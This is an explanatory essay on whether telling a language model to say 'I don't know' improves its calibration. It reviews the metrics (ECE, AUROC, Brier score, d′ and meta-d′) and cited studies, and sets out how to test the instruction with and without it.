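# Does telling a language model to admit ignorance improve its calibration?

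## What the instruction asks for and what calibration means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tends to answer factual questions in the same assured tone whether the answer is right or wrong. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. People who depend on such answers often add an instruction to their request, telling the model to say "I don't know" if it is unsure, to hedge where there is doubt, or to state how confident it is. They hope for better calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right.

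If someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known composer, it might answer "9 April". If they ask again and add "Say you don't know if you are unsure", it might answer "I don't know". The model's confidence may now track its accuracy better, so that it declines the questions it would have got wrong and still answers the ones it would have got right. Or only its tone may have changed, so that it declines more often whether or not it knows the answer, as readily for Einstein's birthday as for the composer's. A single question can't distinguish these explanations, because the model would say "I don't know" in either case. Distinguishing them takes many questions, including plenty that the model can answer.

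The instruction may also do nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only "if you know". In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Asked under the same condition how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word has one D. These are anecdotes from May 2025, and "if you know" does not specify what the model should write otherwise. Still, the model followed the requested format and gave no sign of applying the condition.

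### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall.

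Faithfulness is the match between the doubt a model expresses and the doubt evident in its behaviour or internal state, whether or not the answer is right. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how far models can monitor themselves, that a model can have either faithfulness or ordinary calibration without the other, for instance when its internal uncertainty doesn't match its accuracy.

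Each property can be present without the others. Imagine three models that answer the same hundred questions and get seventy right.

- Model A states 70% confidence every time. When someone repeats the questions, it gives the same seventy right answers again but a new wrong answer to each of the other thirty. It is calibrated. It has no discrimination, since every answer carries the same number, and it is unfaithful, since its behaviour reveals doubt about thirty questions only.
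- Model B behaves just like Model A on repetition, but states 95% for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect. Its calibration is poor, because none of the answers at 90% is right, and 90% is hardly a faithful description of an answer that changes with every asking.
- Model C gives the same hundred answers however often one asks, and states 100% for all of them. Its words fit its behaviour, so it is faithful, but thirty of its certainties are false and nothing marks them out.

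This matters for the composer example because its two readings are not strictly exclusive. Suppose an instruction lowers every stated confidence by twenty points. If the model was overconfident, its calibration may well improve, but its discrimination will not change. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that shifting all confidences by the same amount doesn't affect AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, because the ranking of answers stays the same. They consider ranking less useful in deployment than meaningful confidence numbers. That seems wrong for someone deciding which of fifty answers to check by hand, who mostly needs the ranking.

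Abstention, or declining to answer, fits the same scheme. When a model abstains, its confidence has in effect fallen below the threshold for answering. An instruction can raise that threshold, and so produce more refusals, without making the model better at distinguishing the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

### Where to look for a model's confidence

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its text, as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("probably"). Research papers usually call it verbalized confidence. Users see it in the model's answers and can ask for it on almost any task.

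Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up its answer. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a model completing "The dog jumped over the" might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model computes these probabilities for every answer without being asked, but outsiders cannot always see them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the request for log probabilities whenever a model reasons before it answers, and they cannot turn off reasoning in two models in that family, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

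Sampling agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Giving three different birthdays in three attempts is close to the lowest possible agreement. Anyone with access to a chatbot can measure it, and Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, recommends comparing repeated runs for this reason. But high agreement is weaker evidence than low agreement, as Model C illustrates.

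A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether a model's answer is right from its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing its output. Because probes require access to these activations, outside researchers can in practice use them only on models with published weights.

These readings can disagree: a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A claim that an instruction "improved calibration" therefore means little unless we know which reading improved. The instruction most visibly changes the text, which is also where a change of tone is easiest to mistake for a change in calibration.

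### The instructions in use

*Permission to say "I don't know"* is the best-known version. Anthropic lists it first among its basic strategies and says that explicitly allowing Claude to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information". Its sample prompt asks for an analysis of a company acquisition and tells Claude to say "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" if it is unsure. Reducing false statements is different from improving calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, and they set such a model aside as degenerate.

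Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, as it stood in January 2026, had a stricter variant. The prompt tells the model to first verify that it has the necessary information or capability, and to reply "No Info" and stop if it cannot. The guide also warned against blunt instructions such as "do not guess" or "do not infer", because a model may apply them so broadly that it fails at basic logic or arithmetic. Google's example of a bad prompt is "What was the profit? Do not infer." Presumably, this could stop a model from working out a profit that the document doesn't state but that follows from its revenue and cost figures.

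*A general call for humility* asks the model to be modest and acknowledge its limits, but doesn't specify when it should behave differently. The closest instruction in the model makers' guides is "name uncertainty without becoming evasive", which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes in a sample assistant personality alongside requests to be warm and polished. The guide's template for longer prompts has a slot for rules about when to abstain, but leaves developers to write them.

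*A request for hedges* asks the model to weaken its claims with words such as "possibly" or "I think". OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends that the model, when unsure, prefer language like "Based on the provided context…" to absolute claims, and never fabricate exact figures. For legal, financial and safety-related answers, it adds a final check in which the model rereads its draft and softens overly strong words such as "always" and "guaranteed". Because this check targets wording, it is as likely to soften a correct "always" as a false one, unless the model can tell them apart. For ambiguous questions, the guide instead advises asking clarifying questions or giving several labelled interpretations. This is sensible because a question with no single answer calls for a different response from one about a fact the model never learned.

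*A request for a percentage* has the model attach a number to each answer, which makes calibration easy to compute. *A stated penalty* tells the model how many points it loses for a wrong answer. For example, it might lose nine points for an error, gain one for a correct answer and get zero for "I don't know". Both come from research, and none of the guides above recommends either.

The makers' advice also changes with their models. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still recommended giving the model permission to admit ignorance, while the prompting advice in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide contained no instruction to do so. One of the guide's sample prompts tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers, although this is meant to stop it from pausing for approval mid-task. Little follows from the omission, because OpenAI wrote the advice to address particular habits it had observed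 in GPT-6 Astra, such as asking too many questions. More seriously, none of these guides includes figures on how its wording affects accuracy or calibration.

### Why models answer by default

Models may need to be asked to say "I don't know" because most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by answering and zero by declining. Answering therefore has the higher average score whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked blindly from 365 days. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, declining is never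 among the best responses under this kind of grading. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise similar model that admits its uncertainty.

They then reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though its ten-point scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. They therefore doubt that adding a few honesty tests would help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

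The argument is strong as a description of incentives, but it rests on theory and a count of benchmarks. It includes no training experiment to show how much the scoring causes any particular model to guess, and Kalai and colleagues write only that optimizing for such tests "may" foster the problem. Other causes probably contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, and that training on human feedback can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. But if training has rewarded guessing to any large degree, an instruction to admit ignorance has to counteract a learned tendency to guess, and the instruction adds no reward for following it.

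Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of wrong answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, even if the text contains no errors. Such a model can still be well calibrated. Before OpenAI refined GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers were a good guide to how often those answers were right, but the later training made them less accurate.

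Telling a model to admit ignorance can work only if the model holds some information about which of its answers are doubtful. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that large models could partly predict whether their own answers were correct. Kalai and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that this signal appears both in a model's replies to questions in ordinary language and in its internal activations. More recently, Liu and colleagues concluded that models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is generally weak to moderate and varies widely between tasks.

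Published measurements of that ability in current models are hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. Someone who adds "say you don't know" to a prompt today therefore has no published baseline and has to measure the model both with and without the instruction.

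## How to test whether the instruction improved anything

Without a published baseline, a tester has to create one by giving the same model the same questions with and without the instruction. The instruction can change the model's answers, how often it answers and its stated confidence at the same time, so most of the procedure involves measuring these effects separately.

### Collecting the answers

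The tester chooses the questions before seeing any results. Every question needs a settled answer that a grader can check, and the set should include many that the model gets right and many that it gets wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how open models respond to scoring rules stated in the prompt. Half of the 1,000 questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects, with 50 from each tenth of the popularity range. A set like this makes it easy to spot a model that declines questions about famous subjects as readily as questions about obscure ones.

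The two runs should differ only in the instruction, because unrelated wording also affects the results. When Moon added a request for short replies to a prompt that already stated a scoring rule, average abstention across twelve versions of four small models fell from 20% to 9%. A third run, with a neutral sentence in place of the instruction, helps distinguish the instruction's effect from the effect of adding any text. Repeating the run without the instruction shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, must also stay the same. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that raising it lowered accuracy and changed how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

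For each question, the tester records the model's answer and its confidence, so the prompt must ask for a confidence number both with and without the instruction. Asking for the number seems to do little harm. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the request left accuracy unchanged and had limited effects on the models' internal probabilities. Clerical errors can do more harm. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of confidence in conversations, corrected one calibration error from 0.58 to 0.50 because an older file had divided confidences by 100 when they were already between 0 and 1. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, dropped about 10% of replies in their worst case, where long answers often hit the length limit before the model gave its confidence. An instruction that makes replies longer could cause more of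 these losses in one run than in the other, so the comparison should use only questions with a usable reply in both.

Token probabilities, where available, should come from the prompt actually in use. Kim and Kang measured the average token probability of the same answers after different text, and it was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

For every question the model abstains from, the tester needs its best guess to tell whether it would have answered correctly. Moon obtained these guesses from a separate run with a prompt that forbade abstaining. The tester could instead ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, but the model may guess less carefully after abstaining than it would if asked afresh.

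Grading needs more checking than it usually gets. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that an automatic grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. Earlier versions of the paper had found that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but this finding disappeared when the grading was corrected. An instruction that makes a model wordier could produce a false drop in accuracy for the same reason. The test also needs a rule for what counts as a refusal. In Moon's main test, 12.7% of replies declined to answer in their first sentence, and the grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions although their first sentence didn't say so.

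### Three scores for confidence

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap within each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − pₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the share of that group that is right, and pₖ is the group's average confidence.

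AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ Pr(p_right = p_wrong)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain. The original version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 like the version above.

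Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The table shows four ways it might state its confidence in those answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all 100 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3625 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% on 60 answers (48 right), 90% on 40 (12 right) | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.3375 | 0.1575 | 0.06 |
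| 80% on the same 60, 30% on the same 40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.06 |

The AUROC of 0.75 is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. The right answer comes from the more confident group and the wrong one from the less confident group with probability 48/60 × 28/40, or 0.56. Both come from the same group, and so tie, with probability 0.38, which adds 0.19.

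ECE is zero in the second row, where every answer carries the same number, and in the fourth, where the numbers separate a mostly right group from a mostly wrong one. A low ECE is therefore no evidence of discrimination. (The next section has a measured case of low ECE with poor discrimination.)

The last two columns split the Brier score into parts. Sanders (1963), analysing weather forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had distinguished two jobs in forecasting: sorting occasions from less to more likely, and labelling each class with a probability. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, gave the split that is now standard:

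Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

where a is overall accuracy. Reliability measures errors of labelling, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures sorting: it is zero if every group is right equally often, and grows as the groups differ. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.24 in every row of the table, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the fourth row, the score is therefore 0 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.18. The sum is exact only when all answers in a group carry the same confidence. As Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains, lumping nearby values together leaves a remainder.

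A hundred questions are enough to compute the metrics but too few to judge whether the instruction helped. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers, chance can easily move an AUROC of 0.75 by 0.09 in either direction. Small samples also inflate ECE, because even a perfectly calibrated model will have groups of answers whose accuracy is slightly above or below their stated confidence. Moon, and Kim and Kang, compute intervals for their results by resampling the questions. In the paired version, the tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both results for each question together, recomputes the difference between the runs, and repeats this a couple of thousand times. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

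### Checking whether accuracy changed

The tester then compares accuracy between the two runs over all the questions, using the model's best guess wherever it abstained. Counting only the questions the model answered would be misleading, because a model can score higher just by declining more hard questions. McNemar's test suits this comparison because it uses only the questions the model got right in one run and wrong in the other. The change in accuracy can be large. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a drop of 19.8 points between two conditions on the same answerable questions.

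Accuracy matters because it can change ECE by itself. If a model always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Even when confidence does change, a lower ECE may not mean better calibration. *Not One Belief* reports that the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 after a user tried to persuade the model, but does not count this as better calibration, because stated confidence was still about 0.3 below accuracy.

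If the instruction did change the answers, the tester can separate its effect on confidence by holding the answers fixed. Under each prompt, the tester shows the model the same earlier answer of its own, and the model states only how likely that answer is to be right. This seems workable, at least for small models. When Kim and Kang gave models back their own answers, stated confidence moved by no more than 0.022 in any setting.

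### Comparing at equal coverage

An instruction to admit ignorance usually lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers. In the earlier example, the model's best guesses are right on 60 of 100 questions. Suppose that without the instruction, it declines 6 of the 40 questions it would get wrong and 1 of the 60 it would get right. With the instruction, it declines 20 of the 40 and 8 of the 60. Accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 63% (59 of 93) to 72% (52 of 72), so the model appears to have improved.

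To test whether the instruction made the model decline the right questions, the tester takes the run without it and removes the 28 answers with the lowest confidence. This leaves 72 answers, the same number as in the run with the instruction. If about 72% of those are right, the original confidence scores identify doubtful answers as well as the refusals do. Removing 28 answers at random would leave accuracy near 60%, so the refusals do carry information, but the confidence scores already contained it.

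Moon's results show how much it can matter to compare methods at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. When told to reply with an answer or "I abstain", under a rule that made answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, the models answered only 7% of questions and got 82% of those right. Moon compared this with a filter applied afterwards, which shows the model its own answer, takes the probability it gives to that answer being correct, rescales that probability, and keeps the answer if the result exceeds 50%. The filter kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The instruction looks better on accuracy, but at equal coverage Moon found no clear difference in which questions the two methods selected.

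Answers that change between prompts complicate the comparison. Under the scoring rule without the extra line, the models discarded more right answers than the probability check would have, and the excess was 6.8% of the abstentions. With two other ways of handling the changed answers, the excess was 1.3% and 14.8%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint stimuli, gives discrimination and threshold a number each. Treat an abstention as an alarm that the answer would be wrong. The hit rate H is the share of would-be wrong answers on which the model abstains, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of would-be right answers on which it abstains. Then

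d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two kinds of question in units of their spread. When abstaining counts as the response, as it does here, a lower threshold, c, means the model abstains more readily. In studies that count answering or acting as the response, such as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), c has the opposite sign.

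In the example, c falls from 1.58 to 0.56, while d′ barely changes, from 1.09 to 1.11. So almost all of the rise in accuracy comes from a more cautious threshold.

Real models can show the same pattern. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applied these formulas to AI agents deciding whether to carry out a task. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was readier to act but hardly better at recognising when it shouldn't. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both numbers rose, d′ from 1.37 to 1.78. In *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), prompting models to be highly cautious mainly moved the threshold.

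The formulas fail when a model always or never abstains, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread for right and wrong answers, but in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions tested. When the spreads differ, d′ can change a little just because the threshold moved, so a small change in d′ is weak evidence that the instruction improved anything.

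Testers who have a confidence number for every question can also express the threshold as a confidence level. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a curve predicting abstention from confidence and question difficulty, and used the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain as the threshold.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC can mislead when accuracy differs between runs or sets of questions. *The future of metacognition research*, a review of how psychologists measure people's knowledge of their own performance, notes that AUROC is unaffected by whether someone is generally confident or doubtful, but changes with how well they do the task. On an easy task, most right answers rest on strong evidence and the errors come from borderline cases, so right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart. An instruction that improved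 a model's answers could therefore raise AUROC without making the model any better at judging them.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Here d′ describes the task itself: how well the model tells positive reviews from negative ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, making full use of the evidence, would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model gave. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

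M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) of 0.7, meaning that its confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The approach comes from psychology. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews it as an alternative to simple correlations between confidence and accuracy. A general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings can distort those correlations.

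*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged the sentiment of sentences, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio did not, and the differences in AUROC followed task performance. In one comparison across both models and tasks, the two measures gave opposite rankings of how well the models judged themselves.

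The M-ratio doesn't fit the birthday questions, or most of what people ask chatbots, because these are open questions. An open question has no pair of answers to discriminate between, so the task has no d′. An earlier version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* used the M-ratio on open questions. The current version explains that doing so derives both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does.

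Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of right and wrong answers, and I is the information that confidence gives about whether an answer is right. In the worked example, the share is zero when the model always states the same number. It is about 0.19 for both two-group patterns, because the measure depends only on how the answers are grouped, not on the labels. On one set of trivia questions, four small models scored between 0.15 and 0.30. AUROC ranked them in the same order, so for open questions a tester loses little by reporting AUROC and accuracy side by side.

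### Rescaling the old scores

In the last comparison, the tester checks whether the same result was possible without the instruction. The tester replaces each confidence number from the run without the instruction with the share of answers at that level that were right. If answers at "95%" were right 80% of the time, 95 becomes 80. Siegert shows that the Brier score of the original numbers minus that of the rescaled ones equals Murphy's reliability term. Resolution stays the same because the answers remain in the same groups.

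Suppose the instructed model states 80% confidence on 60 answers and 30% on the other 40, for a Brier score of 0.18. If the uninstructed model had stated 95% and 90% on those same groups, rescaling its confidence with a lookup table would also have given 0.18, so the instruction would have added nothing beyond rescaling. If the uninstructed model had stated 95% on every answer, rescaling would have changed that to 60% on every answer, for a score of 0.24, and the remaining 0.06 improvement would be new resolution from the instruction.

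The tester should work out the new labels on some questions and score them on others. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that splitting the score into components on a single set of data overstates what rescaling could achieve. Moon divided the questions into five parts and rescaled each part using labels from the other four. The fitted curve could never fall as the original confidence rose, which preserves the ranking of answers except for new ties.

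Rescaling the instructed run in the same way also helps. If the two runs are equally accurate, any remaining difference between their rescaled Brier scores comes from discrimination alone.

### Three outcomes

An instruction that does anything to confidence can have three results, and the later sections sort their evidence by them.

*The level of confidence changed.* For example, a model's stated confidence drops from 95% to 60% on every answer, and 60% of its answers are correct. ECE falls from 0.35 to 0, while AUROC stays at 0.5. With refusals, the equivalent is a lower c and an unchanged d′.

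*Existing information became readable.* The model used to state 95% on one group of answers and 90% on the other, and with the instruction it states 80% and 30%. AUROC is 0.75 either way, so the instruction added no information. But hardly anyone would treat an answer at 90% differently from one at 95%, and most people would check one at 30%. This case also includes an instruction that spreads out stated numbers that were all alike, if the model's token probabilities already ranked the answers well but the user couldn't see them.

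*Discrimination improved* if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than any confidence measure recorded in the uninstructed run. Rescaling confidence doesn't change AUROC, so a higher AUROC on the same answers means that their ranking by confidence has changed. If a study measured only stated confidence, a higher AUROC shows that the stated numbers discriminate better, but not whether the model already had the information without the instruction.

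### Does a change of level count as an improvement?

Lowering every stated confidence to match the model's overall accuracy improves calibration by definition. In the worked example, moving from 95% to 60% on every answer lowers the Brier score by 0.1225, about twice the 0.06 gained by then sorting the answers into groups. In the example in Brier's 1950 paper, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.42 on the original scale, better than the 0.44 for one who said 20%. Brier thought the first forecaster deserved credit for recognising an unusually wet spell, even without being able to tell one occasion from another. The level of confidence also matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model at all. Someone who acts on any answer above 90% without checking it would accept all 40 wrong answers from the model that states 95% and none from the model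 that states 60%.

The first argument against counting a flat 60% label as an improvement is that the change is so easy to make. The forecasters Zhu and Ebert write that reliability can in principle always be corrected statistically, whereas resolution cannot. A flat 60% also doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Someone with 60 answers labelled 80% and 40 labelled 30% could check only the 40 less confident answers and catch 28 of the 40 errors. If all 100 were labelled 60%, checking 40 at random would catch 16 on average.

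In practice, correcting the level is harder because it takes questions with known answers, which most people using a chatbot don't have. With 100 such questions, Moon's rescaled rule for one model did worse than always abstaining when an answer had to be more than 75% likely to be right, and it needed 200 to do better. Corrections also transfer poorly to other questions and prompts. Labels that Moon fitted on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, again did worse than always abstaining when applied to PopQA at the 75% threshold, and Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt didn't carry over to another. An instruction that set the level about right without such a correction would therefore be useful.

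The more serious objection is that the new confidence level may match the model's accuracy only by luck. If the instruction makes a model state 60% confidence in every answer, the model will look perfectly calibrated on questions it gets right 60% of the time. On an easier set, where it is right 90% of the time, the same 60% gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30, while the 95% it states without the instruction would give 0.05.

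A second set of questions, clearly different in difficulty, can show whether the instruction improved calibration. If the model's stated confidence is 60% on both sets, the instruction has only lowered its confidence, and the good ECE on the first set was a coincidence. If it is 60% on the hard set and 90% on the easy one, confidence is following accuracy, which is an improvement. Pooling two such sets of 100 questions gives an AUROC of 0.70, even though every answer within a set has the same stated confidence.

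## Comparing stated confidence, token probabilities and probes

To find out whether an instruction made a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or only got it to put existing information into words, a tester has to compare stated confidence with token probability, sampling agreement and, where the model's weights are available, a probe. Researchers have made such comparisons since at least 2023 and disagreed about which measure is best. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they took the measurements.

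### How to take each reading

Stated confidence requires only the model's text. The tester asks for a number or label, either with the answer or in a follow-up question, and extracts it from the reply. But models use few of the available numbers, which makes it hard to rank their answers by confidence. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right.

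The wording of an answer can also change the confidence a model states in it. Kim and Kang showed models two correct forms of the same trivia answer, and the models gave the dataset's preferred form 0.114 more confidence than the alternative. They gave a right answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of such pairs they gave both the same number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence better predicts whether a model will stand by its answer than whether the answer is correct.

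Token probability requires access to the probabilities behind the text, which most deployed models don't expose, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. The mean is easier to compare between answers, but unlike the product, it is not the probability of anything, and there is no strong reason to expect 60% of the answers scoring 0.6 to be right.

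Even the plain product of the token probabilities is the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that the claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it but the claim is false. Conversely, a model may put all its probability on one date but split it between "9 April" and "April 9", which makes each form look uncertain.

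Long reasoning makes the problem worse. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard ways of scoring a whole solution from its token probabilities, using eight models and four sets of maths problems. The average ECE was between 0.33 and 0.42. An existing method does somewhat better by multiplying the probabilities of only the tokens most relevant to the final answer. But when Li and colleagues replaced these probabilities with a single constant, calibration generally improved further. The score then depended only on how many tokens the method selected, so the method's advantage apparently didn't come from the probabilities themselves.

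Another method, similar to Moon's filter, combines stated confidence with token probability. The tester asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "Yes" or "True" as the model's confidence.

Measuring agreement across sampled answers requires access only to the model's text, but it takes several runs per question, often ten, and a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

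A probe takes the most work. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers and save its activations at one layer, for example at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They label each question according to whether the model's answer turned out to be right. Then they fit a simple classifier to predict that label from the activations:

P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

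Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers that the fitting adjusts, and σ is a function that maps any value to a number between 0 and 1. Finally, they test the probe on questions not used in the fitting.

A probe has an advantage in any comparison of expected calibration error (ECE) because it is trained on questions labelled by whether the model answered correctly. This training brings the probe's average confidence close to the model's accuracy on those questions, while stated confidence gets no such correction. A fair comparison would also rescale stated confidence using the same labelled questions.

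### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reported that chat models often state confidences that are better calibrated than their own probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for what they called its conditional probability. Many of the models they tested did not offer token probabilities, so they measured sampling agreement instead, asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. For Claude 1 on science questions, stated confidence was less well calibrated than sampling agreement, with an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216.

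Xiong and colleagues found that methods with access to the model's internal information ranked answers slightly better than methods using only its text. They called the gap narrow, giving as an example AUROCs of 0.605 and 0.522 respectively. Neither kind of method did well, since an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four models add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They compared these labels with token probability, split into the same two classes at a cut-off. For ChatGPT, the stated label matched correctness for 53% of answers, while the class based on token probability matched it for 67%. But they chose the cut-off using labelled questions from the same dataset, and the best cut-off varied considerably between datasets.

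Part of token probability's advantage also came simply from marking more answers as uncertain. Llama 2 answered 30% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched correctness 70% of the time. Token probability with a tuned cut-off reached 73%, and the stated label 45%. Most of the difference for this model therefore came from expressing doubt often enough, which doesn't require telling right answers from wrong ones. ChatGPT's 67% is more impressive, because calling every answer uncertain would have given 58%.

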